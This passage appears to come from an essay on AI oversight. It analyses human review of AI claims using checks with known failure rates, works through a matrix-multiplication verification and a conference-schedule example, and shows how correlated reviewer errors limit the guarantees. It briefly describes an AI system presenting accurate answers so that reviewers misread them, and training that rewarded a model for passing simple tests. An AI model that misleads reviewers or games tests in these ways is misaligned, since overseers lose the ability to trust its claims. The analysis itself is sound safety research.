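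Irving's reply doesn't address this example directly, and Wei Dai himself wasn't sure how relevant it is. The example's force depends on how widely the evidence is spread across questions. A claim about one obscure technical detail may depend on only a handful of questions, which Bob can easily overwrite within the allowance. A broad claim with many independent lines of support is safer. Measuring the allowance on the questions in this debate would also stop Bob from overwriting everything relevant, but then the engineer needs to know how often humans are wrong on those questions.

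### Checks with known failure rates

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's account of human review gives the person a different job. In the formal debates, human judgments define what is correct. Here the truth is fixed separately, and the person carries out checks and sometimes gets them wrong. The resulting guarantee is about correctness, and it depends on two rates:

- q is the largest chance that a check passes a false claim when the person carries it out correctly.
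- 1−c is the largest chance that the person carries it out wrongly.

A false claim fails a round if the person does the check correctly and the check exposes the problem. This happens with probability at least c(1−q), so a false claim passes with probability at most

1 − c(1−q).

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an AI system claims that multiplying two large matrices (tables of numbers), A and B, gives C. The reviewer draws a random list t of zeros and ones, obtains A(Bt) and Ct from the system with the help of an exact calculator, and compares them. If C contains any error, the results differ at least half the time, so q = 1/2. Suppose the reviewer does each check correctly at least 99% of the time. A false claim then passes a round with probability at most 1 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 50.5%. Suppose also that when the claim is true, the system supplies what the check needs 99% of the time.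 The reviewer accepts the claim only if every check passes.

| Checks | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.9% | 94.1% |
| 4 | 6.5% | 92.3% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 88.6% |

If the engineer wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones, five is the only number of checks that meets both requirements. Zhang and colleagues also arrive at five, using slightly different rates. They assumed the human rates in their example, and nobody has yet measured them.

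Multiplying the limits for each round requires each limit to hold whatever happened in earlier rounds, though the rounds need not be independent. An average success rate doesn't establish this. Suppose one reviewer in ten misunderstands the procedure and passes every check, while the other nine make no mistakes, so 90% of checks are carried out correctly on average. Suppose also that a correct check catches a false claim half the time. If errors were independent, a false claim would survive five checks with probability 0.55⁵, or 5.0%, and ten checks with probability 0.3%. When the same reviewer does every check, the probabilities are 12.8% and 10.1%. More checks can't bring the risk below 10%, because a reviewer who misunderstands the procedure makes the same mistake every time.

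The limits must also hold against a system that is trying to get past the reviewer. A random draw achieves this for q, since the system has to commit to C before t is revealed. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study lacked this protection because they wrote simple, predictable tests, and training had rewarded the model for passing simple tests. The limit on c must also hold for a system that answers every request accurately but lays out its answers so that people misread them. Accuracy measured on clearly presented answers is little evidence that it does.

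Even where q is known, it can be too close to 1 to be useful. Zhang and colleagues consider a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as no speaker having to be in two rooms at once. A reviewer who checks one random requirement per round has at least a 1% chance of finding a conflict if there is one. If the reviewer does 90% of checks correctly, it takes 332 passed checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad schedule down to 5%, which is more work than going through all 100 requirements once.

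The schedule comes with a complete list of requirements to sample from, but the question of whether an honesty test on a weak model provides any evidence about a stronger one does not break down into such a list. Without a list, or some other check with a known chance of exposing a false claim, we have no basis for setting q below 1, and at q = 1 a passed check adds no evidence.
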